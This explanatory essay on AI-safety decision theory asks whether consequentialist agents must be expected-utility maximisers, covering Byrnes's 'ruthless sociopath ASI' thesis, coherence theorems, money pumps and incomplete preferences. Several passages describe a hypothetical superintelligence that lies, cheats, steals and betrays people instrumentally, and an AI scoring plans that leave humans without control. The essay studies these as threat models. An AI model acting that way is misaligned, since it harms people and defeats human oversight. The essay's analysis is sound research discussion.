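# Does consequentialist reasoning imply maximisation? Agents that maximise and agents that do not care

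## What do "consequentialist", "maximiser" and "ruthless sociopath" mean?

In writing on AI safety, a consequentialist is an agent that chooses actions for their predicted outcomes. A maximiser is an agent that always pursues the highest attainable value of some quantity. Arguments about AI risk often use the two descriptions together. A stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that ranks every possible future by the number of paperclips in it. But an agent could fit one description without fitting the other, and an agent that fits either may or may not care about anyone. A dispute in February 2026 centred on these differences.

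That month Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all tasks) will by default be a "ruthless sociopath". He means an AI that is ready to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and that doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He argues that only algorithms that search for actions that bring about desired outcomes can make an AI that capable, and that such algorithms will produce ruthless sociopaths unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

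One reader answered with a comparison to lasers. Real lasers are imperfect and their power stays finite, but a pessimist looking at simple equations in which light amplifies without limit might predict that someone will soon build an infinitely powerful one and burn up the planet. The reader wrote that a perfect consequentialist is likewise a "friction-less sphere in a vacuum", easy to describe mathematically and rather hard to make. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, calculated only what happened on the chessboard, so it would not have given up a pawn to save humanity or bribed a judge. The reader allowed that an AI able to redesign itself might end up very close to the ideal.

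Byrnes replied that perfection was a "red herring". He agreed that perfect consequentialism is impossible for anything with bounded computing power, and said he had never predicted it. He argued that an agent can make mistakes and still be a ruthless sociopath. He also agreed that people can build systems with narrow skills, such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which cannot reason about blackmail. This did little to reassure him, because he expects people sooner or later to build AIs that can run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms on their own.

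A second reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked why consequentialism had to be maximising. Byrnes answered that his headline claim was "ruthless sociopath", not "maximizing", and that by "ruthless sociopath" he meant an agent that lacks intrinsic concern for other people's welfare. The reader accepted the correction.

### Choosing for consequences

The entry *Consequentialist cognition* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes consequentialist reasoning as means-end choice, in which an agent does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. For example, people usually go to the airport to get somewhere else, such as Oxford, rather than because they like airports.

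The definition is simple but requires several abilities. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximiser, given the chance, will improve its own intelligence. For the prediction to hold, the machine must be able to forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it does not, and it must expect more paperclips if it does. It must also rank outcomes by their number of paperclips and output the action whose forecast ranks higher. If any of these conditions fails, the prediction fails, however much the machine "likes" paperclips.

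One way to do this reasoning is to work backwards from the goal, asking what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until the agent reaches something it can do now. Apes can do this to a limited extent. A passage quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, describes a 1970 experiment by Dohl in which chimpanzees learned to choose between two keys. One key started a sequence of five transparent boxes leading to food, and the other started a sequence leading nowhere.

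Means-end choice can also be confined to a narrow domain. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist about chess positions and about nothing else. According to Arbital, humans differ in that their chains of means and ends cross from one domain to another. For example, a good move wins a game, which helps to win a tournament, and the prize money pays for a hired car to drive to the shop for milk. Deep Blue did not try to bribe judges, but only because it had no way of representing a judge, not because it had any scruple about bribery.

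Consequentialism in moral philosophy is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, counts the welfare of everyone affected. Consequentialist reasoning, as the term is used here, is a way of deciding what to do, and the outcomes the agent prefers may be good or bad. A burglar who watches a house to learn when the owners go out is reasoning this way, and so is a philosopher who rejects the ethical theory but checks the timetable to avoid missing a train. Byrnes's ruthless sociopath would be a consequentialist in how it decides, but would give other people's welfare none of the weight that utilitarianism requires.

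### Utility and the strict maximiser

If an agent knows what each action will lead to, it only needs to rank the outcomes. Agents usually do not know this, and according to Arbital, a coherent agent then needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

Take a piece of software that picks delivery routes. It gives utility 10 to a parcel's arriving today, 6 to its arriving tomorrow and 0 to its getting lost. The mountain road offers an even chance of arrival today and an even chance of loss. The coast road offers a 90 per cent chance of arrival tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of loss. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them:

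- mountain road: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- coast road: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4

The coast road scores higher. If the utility of arriving tomorrow is lowered from 6 to 5 and nothing else changes, the coast road's score falls to 4.5 and the mountain road scores higher instead. Yet the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, with today better than tomorrow and tomorrow better than never. To choose a road, the software therefore needs a measure of how much better each outcome is than the next, as well as the ranking.

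A strict maximiser always takes an action with the highest expected utility among all those open to it. This standard is severe because it includes actions the agent never considers. Suppose the first set of numbers also included a forest road with a 55 per cent chance of arrival today and a 45 per cent chance of loss, for an expected utility of 5.5. Software that never considers the forest road and sends the parcel along the coast falls short of strict maximisation by a tenth of a unit, but it has still compared forecasts and chosen for the sake of an outcome. The laser comparison relies on this gap between choosing for the sake of an outcome and strictly maximising, which is common in real agents.

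### The ruthless sociopath

Byrnes defines a ruthless sociopath as an agent, human or artificial, that has "callous indifference" to how other people fare and cares just as little about norms and virtues. He makes one exception, which is that the agent takes account of these things when they affect its own "selfish" goals. The term is not a clinical diagnosis.

Indifference is different from malice. Suppose an agent scores outcomes by how far its own goal is met, plus other people's welfare multiplied by some weight. A positive weight is intrinsic concern, meaning that the agent values others' welfare for its own sake. A negative weight is malice, since the agent will give up some of its own goal to make others worse off. The ruthless sociopath's weight is zero, so it sees no value in harm itself but will do any amount of it to advance its own goal even slightly.

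The exception matters in practice because it allows a great deal of decent behaviour. An agent with a weight of zero may still attend closely to people who can help it or stop it. This concern is instrumental and lasts only as long as the reason for it. Byrnes says in reply to the second reader that such an agent will act kindly while kindness is in its interest and will not hesitate to betray you once it is not. "Selfish" is used loosely here, since the agent's goals have to be its own but need not be about itself. A paperclip maximiser that would melt itself down for wire still counts as selfish in this sense.

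Norms and virtues belong in the definition because an agent could lack respect for honesty or promises as thoroughly as it lacks sympathy. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes writes that people who pick up a social norm commonly take pride in following it even when nobody is watching. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" instead. The two motives would usually produce much the same behaviour.

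Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" narrowly, for an agent with no concern for others at all. When a reader pointed to the long human record of conquest and cruelty, he answered that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath in his sense or in the everyday one. He agreed that such agents can be callous, and that an ASI that was not a sociopath might still kill everyone. His prediction that concern will be missing altogether is easier to refute than a general warning that powerful AI may treat people badly, and evidence of bad treatment would not be enough to confirm it.

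### Where an algorithm gets its competence

In replying to the laser comparison, Byrnes draws a further distinction, which depends on how AI systems get their skills. The relevant methods are reinforcement learning, model-based planning and imitative learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that strengthens behaviour followed by high scores from a reward function. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happened. A system learning the video game Pong moves its paddle roughly at random at first, and training makes the moves that preceded a won point more likely. Byrnes also applies the term to people. When a mathematician tries a proof strategy and it fails, he becomes a little less inclined to try it on the next similar problem, and Byrnes counts this as RL in the mathematician's brain.

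Model-based planning algorithms use a model to predict what each candidate action would lead to, score the predicted results, and pick an action whose results score well. Chess programs that search the tree of possible moves work this way. Byrnes mostly worries about what he calls "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, which would combine planning with actor-critic RL, in which one part of the system selects actions and another learns to estimate future reward.

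In imitative learning, developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do in many different situations, and then have it do that. The main example is the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, which first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Byrnes claims that LLMs get their capabilities almost entirely from this first stage, though developers then train them further, partly with RL. He concedes that the claim is not obvious, and one of his readers objected that the share of RL keeps growing.

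The word "consequentialist" can describe an agent that forecasts the outcomes of its options, compares them and chooses. Byrnes says he was using "consequentialism" for something else, the "power-source" beneath a family of AI techniques that includes most RL and model-based planning. An AI that builds up a company over several years has found a long series of effective actions that it could never have found by choosing at random. In Byrnes's view, only two explanations of how it found them work in practice. Either some process selected the actions because of their consequences, or the system copied them from people who already knew what to do.

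A system can be consequentialist in either sense without the other. Arbital points out that a Pong player trained by RL may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves and may simply repeat what won before. Arbital calls such a system "pseudoconsequentialist", and the difference shows when the environment changes. Natural selection, its other example, shaped human bodies and drives around reproduction but did not react at once when people began to use birth control. Neither the Pong player nor natural selection needs to forecast anything, but whatever competence they have comes from outcomes. An LLM can be the opposite case. It can pursue a goal through many steps, and Byrnes sees no conflict between that and his claim about imitation, because the human text it learned from is full of people pursuing goals. Arbital similarly argues that an AI that imitates a human doing consequentialist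 reasoning must represent that reasoning somewhere inside itself.

Taken this way, Byrnes's thesis survives the laser comparison, since a process can select actions by their results, and do it well enough to be formidable, without finding the best one. But Byrnes still needs a separate argument that a system which gains its competence this way will lack concern for others, because knowing that outcomes shaped a system's skills does not tell us what the finished system values. His own account of human beings illustrates the problem. He holds that the brain runs on learning algorithms of the same family and that most people are nevertheless not ruthless, which he credits chiefly to an unusual reward function supplied by evolution.

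### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from confusing how an agent decides with how well it does so and what it cares about. "Consequentialist reasoning" describes how an agent decides. "Strict maximiser" adds a standard of performance that no real machine will meet, as the laser comparison correctly illustrates. "Ruthless sociopath" describes what the agent cares about, and poor performance is no evidence that an agent isn't one. An incompetent swindler can choose his lies for their effects, choose them badly, and still feel nothing for the people he robs.

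The delivery software decides by comparing expected utilities, and it carries out this procedure badly when it overlooks the forest road. Its list of utilities specifies what it cares about. The list has entries for a parcel that arrives today, one that arrives tomorrow and one that gets lost, but none for a cyclist on the road. A better search would find the forest route but would not change the list.

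## Must an agent that pursues outcomes maximise a single quantity?

The delivery software compares expected utilities because its programmers gave it a list of numbers. Most agents have no such list. The main reason to expect a capable agent to behave as if it had one is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. People in the debate disagree about whether an agent that pursues outcomes well must meet the theorem's conditions, though none of them doubts the theorem itself.

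### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery in this sense is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The mountain road, with its even chance of arrival today and of loss, is a lottery, and a certain outcome counts as one too. The conditions are four axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) sets out in *There are no coherence theorems*:

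- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and worse than Y when the chance of Z is large enough.

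Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function fits those preferences. A function fits if it gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another exactly when the agent prefers the first.

The proof derives the numbers from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent chooses delivery routes without any utilities in mind, and that its best outcome is arrival today and its worst is loss. We offer it a choice between certain arrival tomorrow and a gamble in which the parcel either arrives today or is lost. The agent takes the gamble if arrival today is very likely, and chooses tomorrow if loss is very likely. Given completeness and continuity, the agent is indifferent at some probability of arrival today between these extremes, say 60 per cent. The utility of arrival tomorrow is then 0.6 on a scale from 0 for loss to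 1 for arrival today, which matches the 6 out of 10 on the software's list.

Independence then lets us replace "tomorrow" with the gamble in any lottery. The coast road has a 90 per cent chance of arrival tomorrow, so the agent values it the same as a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent chance of arrival today. The mountain road has a 50 per cent chance of arrival today. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

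The agent does not have to do any of this arithmetic. The utilities summarise its preferences, and doubling them all or adding a million to each would summarise the same preferences equally well. The theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, though a later one by the statistician Leonard Savage constructs them from preferences too. As Thornley stresses, neither theorem covers what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. To show that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms, we need a separate argument that breaking them would leave it worse off.

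### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus some money. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom, and he pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and he accepts each time. He ends up with mushroom again and one cent less, and he would lose another cent each time the cycle was repeated.

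No utility function fits this diner, since it would have to assign onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. Yudkowsky calls the diner's behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. In this case, the better strategy is to keep the mushroom slice and the cent.

The argument assumes that the diner cares which pizza he ends up with. Byrnes (2021) points this out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, where he imagines a customer who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. That customer cares about what happens during the meal, not which pizza he ends up with, so he is spending the cents on something he enjoys.

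A diner who does care about the pizza, and who knows the whole series of offers in advance, can see where it leads and stop partway. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* that foresight defeats the simple pump, but he constructs another that works on agents who have it. With pizza, the waiter announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the bargaining. The diner may pay a cent to keep his mushroom slice. If he declines, he may swap it for onion, and if he declines that, for pineapple.

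The diner reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take pineapple because he prefers it to mushroom. At the middle offer he would therefore be choosing between onion now and pineapple later, and he would take onion. So at the opening offer he is choosing between onion and mushroom less a cent, and he prefers the mushroom. He pays a cent to keep a slice that he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. He predicted his later choices correctly, so the fault must lie in his preferences.

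In a comment on Thornley's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proved a version of this point. If an agent has a fixed price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no circuit of moves can extract money from it, then its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it falls well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent without cyclic preferences can still violate other axioms, including completeness, on which most of the argument depends.

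### Options that the agent does not rank

The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, a remark quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). The axiom can look harmless because an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, and if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, we might conclude that it is indifferent.

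Thornley answers that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which we can distinguish by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. Now suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she still has no preference after we add a dollar to the egg, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps.

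A gap in her preferences also seems to expose her to a money pump. Suppose she has the egg and would rather keep it than have it with a dollar less in her purse, but she does not rank the album against either option. A dealer offers her the album for the egg, and she may agree because she does not prefer the egg. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She may agree again, because she does not prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. She now has the egg but has lost a dollar she could have kept, though her preferences allowed each swap.

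No single utility function fits her preferences. Since she prefers neither A nor B, the function would have to assign them equal numbers, and likewise B and A-minus. A and A-minus would then be equal, but she prefers A. A set of utility functions does fit her preferences, with one option preferred to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removed completeness from a standard list of axioms and proved that a set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences.

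Thornley's rule protects the agent from the dealer by having her never take an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After trading the egg (A) for the album (B), she refuses A-minus because it is worse than A, and she keeps the album. She has lost nothing by her own standards, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley shows that the rule will not force an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A in order to choose later between B and C, where B is worse than A and C is worse than B. The rule forbids B, which leaves the agent with C even though it prefers B. But by transitivity C is also worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would never have passed up A.

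### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" cited by many writers on AI safety and found none showing that any agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless some utility function fits its behaviour. These writers had used that claim to argue that highly capable AI, if it does not follow dominated strategies, must behave like a maximiser of expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not involve dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments show how to exploit only those agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability or who revise them in the wrong way. The complete class theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

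Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in plain English cannot list them all. He eventually agreed that no coherence theorem exists under Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd and thought that others, himself included, had already made the underlying criticism. By the end they disagreed mostly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake, and neither thought that a theorem about dominated strategies proves completeness without further assumptions.

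Gustafsson thinks completeness can be defended, and he would reject Thornley's rule. When the dealer offers A-minus for the album, the egg on its original terms is no longer available. In Gustafsson's view, only the options still open should guide her, so it doesn't matter that she once turned the egg down on those terms. He calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. If it is right, it is not irrational for her to take A-minus, and her mistake was to give up the egg earlier, when she could see that she might end up worse off and could not end up with anything she preferred.

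Caution at the first step would save her from this dealer. But Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which the same caution, together with Separability, forces an agent with a preferential gap to pay for something it could have had for free. He concludes that preferential gaps are irrational.

Gustafsson, however, asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will do. Gustafsson does not assume that money pumps are likely to occur or that agents with faulty preferences will suffer. A program can easily keep a record of the options it has refused and consult it before each choice. If that protects the program from loss, its designers have little reason to remove the record just because a philosopher says the program is honouring sunk costs. Gustafsson's argument is therefore weaker as a forecast about AI than as an account of rational choice.

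Petersen (2023) strengthened Thornley's side with a formal result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He requires that an agent's preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, which is stricter than requiring only that they never force it into a sure loss. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice and picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan.

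The result extends to choices under uncertainty if the agent works backwards from its later decisions. It requires only that the agent's preferences never form a circle containing a strict preference, so they need not be complete or fully transitive. The owner of the egg meets this condition, but the diner with his three pizzas does not.

Continuity is also hard to support with a money pump, and Gustafsson claims only "almost" a money-pump argument for it. Suppose an agent fears some disaster so much that it will pay a cent to remove any chance of it, even one in a billion. The agent gets what it pays for each time, so nobody has led it into a sure loss, though its choices may seem foolish. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

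The philosopher Adam Bales rejects that equation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, as Riley Harris explains in a summary for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales also rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation and that we could predict what a maximiser of expected utility will do. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that behaving as such a maximiser can have drawbacks and bring only limited benefits.

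How much incoherence harms an agent depends on its environment, because an agent loses money to a money pump only if it meets someone who operates one. Shah made this point about his own small theorem. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that coherence arguments reveal a force pushing agents towards consistent pursuit of outcomes, a claim that is easier to defend than a theorem would be. The force can be strong or weak, and other forces can oppose it, so we would have to look at how developers train and use a given system to learn how much the force affects it.

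### Would an agent gain by filling in its preferences?

Even if gaps never led to a sure loss, an agent might do better without them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), although Wentworth had taken the opposite view four years earlier. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
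|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the other one. As a single agent, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. If someone offers them anchovy for their mushroom pizza, Wentworth vetoes the swap. If they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, Lorell vetoes it. So they can be stuck with mushroom even though two swaps would have got them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

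Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract, signed before any offers arrive. Suppose that over a hundred evenings the pair would get 20 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 40 chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni. If both men gave up their vetoes, they would eat anchovy less often, and Lorell might be worse off. So Wentworth gives up his veto completely, and Lorell gives up his with a probability of one half. On average, 20 evenings then move from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy evenings stays the same, while 20 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, which benefits both men. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, until a single utility function fits them.

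Thornley replied that the pair get stuck because their veto rule considers one swap at a time. He proposed that an agent should instead avoid any series of trades if another available series does at least as well by each of its utility functions and better by at least one. An agent that follows this rule, and sees that swapping to anchovy will let it swap to pepperoni, makes both swaps without a contract. If it does not see this, it will not know it has missed anything, so it will be under no pressure to change its preferences. Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but he thinks coherence arguments were meant to establish a different conclusion.

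Wentworth objected that an agent may think hard about the future and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If it thinks there is an even chance that someone will offer pepperoni once it holds anchovy, then accepting anchovy means choosing a lottery between the two, which the agent can compare with mushroom. This protects the agent from knowingly choosing a dominated plan, but Thornley acknowledges that an agent following his rule may still be indifferent to completing its preferences, and that this remains a problem for him.

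An agent that makes many choices might also gradually lose the gaps in its preferences, as each refusal rules out something it could have taken later. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it does not happen when an agent knows what choices lie ahead, since the agent was free at the outset to adopt any of several plans. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay.

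Some trammelling can occur if new options appear without warning, but Petersen proves a limit to it when the options fall into groups such that the agent can rank any two in the same group but no two from different groups. If the agent's preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, it will always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

Wentworth commented that the proof defines the problem away. An agent that picks a plan arbitrarily at the start and then follows it behaves from then on like an agent with complete preferences, and behaviour is what matters for safety. The objection has force if we hope to use gaps in a system's preferences to influence what it does after it has settled on a plan, as Thornley's proposal for AI that accepts shutdown would. But it does not show that pursuing outcomes requires complete preferences, since the mule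 reaches the hay without them.

### Two goals and no fixed exchange rate

Many agents have gaps because they have more than one goal. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that such an agent must at least weigh its goals against each other. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 1 orange and 5 apples, three fewer apples than she started with, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she bought and got only 2 or 3 for each one she sold. Yudkowsky argues that if someone's trades fit no consistent set of prices, another set of trades would have left them with more of something and no less of anything else.

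An agent with two goals can still make a reasonable choice that no pair of weights would produce. Suppose a clinic has one grant and three ways to spend it. It can treat ten children and no old people (10,0), four of each (4,4), or no children and ten old people (0,10). Neither of the other options beats (4,4) on both goals, since each leaves one group untreated.

Now let the clinic give each child a weight of w and each old person a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. The options then score as follows:

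- (10,0): 10w
- (4,4): 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- (0,10): 10(1 − w)

The first option scores at least 5 if w is a half or more, and the last option does if w is a half or less. The middle option always scores 4, so it never wins. A clinic that adds up its goals this way will always neglect one group entirely, even if it gives them equal weight.

A graph of the options, with children on the horizontal axis and old people on the vertical axis, shows why. The weights fix the slope of a ruler, and maximising the weighted sum amounts to sliding the ruler outwards until it touches the last point. The point (4,4) lies below the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10), so at any slope the ruler reaches one of those ends after it has passed (4,4). Maximising a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge.

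The clinic can reach that straight line by tossing a coin. If heads means (10,0) and tails means (0,10), it will treat five children and five old people on average, which beats (4,4) on both counts. So (4,4) is dominated if the clinic can randomise as it likes and judges each goal by its average. In general, when an agent judges its goals this way and can choose any lottery over the options, any choice that is not dominated has the highest score under some set of weights.

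But the clinic might reasonably refuse to toss the coin. Every toss leaves one group with nothing, and the manager may care more about avoiding that than about treating one extra patient on average in each group. The number of people treated is not a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense unless it also reflects the agent's attitude to risk. The coin would serve each goal better if the 10s, 4s and 0s were such utilities, but if they are simply numbers of patients, the clinic has not made a mistake by choosing (4,4).

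An agent that chooses (4,4) may still be maximising something. It might be maximising the number of patients in the group that does worse. That number is 4 for the middle option and 0 for either of the others, so it is also 0 however the coin lands. Or the agent might add the square roots of the two numbers, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the middle option and about 3.2 for each of the others. Each of these rules fits a single utility function that satisfies all four axioms. The choice of (4,4) is therefore evidence only against maximising a weighted sum, and an agent that refuses to trade its goals at a fixed rate can still be a strict maximiser.

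The coin becomes more attractive when the same choice is repeated many times. Over a hundred grants, a clinic that always picks the middle option treats 400 children and 400 old people, while one that alternates between the extremes treats 500 of each and leaves neither group out for long. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing in this situation, and he himself notes that the options must be small enough relative to the budget. Inconsistent weights lead to waste when an agent makes many small choices, but they need not when it makes one large choice that it cannot divide.

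How an AI combines its goals could matter for its design. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches a machine that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and how well it keeps humans in control, then combines the scores by "weighted average or something more complicated". With scores like the clinic's, a weighted average would reject the plan that did moderately well on both and might pick one that left humans with no control.

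### What choosing for outcomes requires

Choosing means to an end requires forecasts and preferences. If an agent cares about where it ends up, and other agents can offer it a series of trades, it also has good reason to avoid cyclic preferences. But it can still leave many pairs of options unranked. To conclude that some utility function fits its behaviour, we must also assume that its preferences satisfy completeness, independence and continuity. According to Gustafsson, his money pumps for transitivity and independence work only on agents whose preferences are already complete, so a reason to doubt completeness is also a reason to doubt the other axioms.

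The missing premise could come from the way people build AI rather than from rationality. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, points out that the reward function in reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly. Developers also align AI with human values using data from people who compare two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that these people must always state a preference and may not call the answers incomparable. Both practices make complete preferences more likely in the finished system but don't guarantee them, because a system trained with a single score need not come to pursue that score.

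Shah and Thornley agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous, and that one must also argue that AI will have goals. Shah thought there were plausible arguments for this that do not rely on coherence. If he is right, preferential gaps are only limited reassurance. The owner of the egg cannot rank it against her album, but she may still go to great lengths to keep a thief from taking both.

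## If behaviour fits a utility function, is the agent a maximiser?

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, some utility function fits everything it does. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising that function, whatever computation produces the behaviour. This property is called as-if maximisation, and without further restrictions everything has it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

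In 2018 Rohin Shah published a method for constructing a utility function for any agent. He defines a history as everything that happens from start to finish, including the agent's own actions. The method assigns utility 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it in fact does, and 0 to all the rest, so the agent gets the maximum utility by acting as it does. The method also works if we have observed only one history because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

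One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If a random number generator controls its motors, the robot has no forecasts and no preferences in any ordinary sense, yet it perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. If it then falls apart, we can choose a function that gives 1 to that as well. A rock likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to staying where it is.

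A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would, by contrast, have a reason to prevent breakdowns, and perhaps to get spare parts and electricity. The two robots might twitch alike for a year, and a utility function would fit each of them, but only the one that wanted to maximise its twitching would be dangerous.

Shah's version of the recipe awards one point for each step at which the agent does what it would do anyway. A reader who had co-written a paper with a similar construction pointed out that this can fail when the agent affects how long its history lasts. Suppose a robot always walks off a ledge at the third step, which ends the run with 3 points. If it stopped at the edge, it would miss one point but could collect seven more by step ten, for a total of 9. A maximiser of points would therefore stop, so the function doesn't fit the robot's behaviour. This can be fixed by awarding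 no points from the first step at which the agent departs from its usual behaviour. Stopping then leaves the robot with 2 points instead of 3.

None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern. Shah regards their theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to compare and unlimited possible gambles, but ten utilities determine every choice among them. The recipe gives no such compact description. We must already know what the robot will do before we can write down its utilities, so they can't help us predict its behaviour, and the robot doesn't consult them either.

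A utility function can fit a process that involves no choice. A ball released in a bowl comes to rest where its potential energy is lowest, so we could define its utility as the negative of that energy. Unlike the function Shah's recipe gives for the robot, this one is simple and predicts where the ball will stop, even though the ball does not compare possible resting places.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic as "technically sound" but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One attempt to find that connection starts from the limited storage of real machines. A robot that can receive ten different images at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ possible sequences. No machine could store a separate arbitrary response to each, so the robot's behaviour must come from a much shorter program. This requirement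 excludes most of the behaviours that Shah's recipe covers, but not those of the twitching robot, whose program is very short.

Another objection is that the twitching robot is stupid, whereas people worry about intelligent systems. Shah replied that an agent could contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose an action. He agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that does not follow from the axioms.

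### The diner and the waiter

A utility function can fit even the diner with circular tastes in pizza. On the reading Byrnes gives in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the diner is paying to make the waiter run. Suppose each trip to the kitchen is worth half a cent to him. One circuit takes three trips and costs one cent, so he gets 1.5 cents' worth of entertainment and comes out half a cent ahead instead of a cent behind. With the same purchases as before, he is now maximising half the number of trips minus the cents he has paid.

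The diner again counts as losing if we allow him preferences only over final states, meaning how things stand after the meal. He finishes with the mushroom slice he started with and one cent less. A utility function over final states can fit him only if it ranks mushroom without the cent at least as high as mushroom with it, so no such function fits him if we also know that he likes money.

Suppose snow closes either the mountain road or the coast road each morning, each equally often, and the delivery software can see which is closed but always takes the mountain road. A utility function over histories can fit this behaviour by giving 1 to any history in which the software takes the mountain road and 0 to all others. If the function can depend only on whether the parcel arrives, it must be flat, giving arrival and loss the same number, because the software chooses arrival over loss on some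 days and loss over arrival on others. But a flat function fits every behaviour, so we must also assume that the agent prefers some final states to others. If we both restrict the function to final states and make this assumption, evidence could refute the claim that the agent maximises utility.

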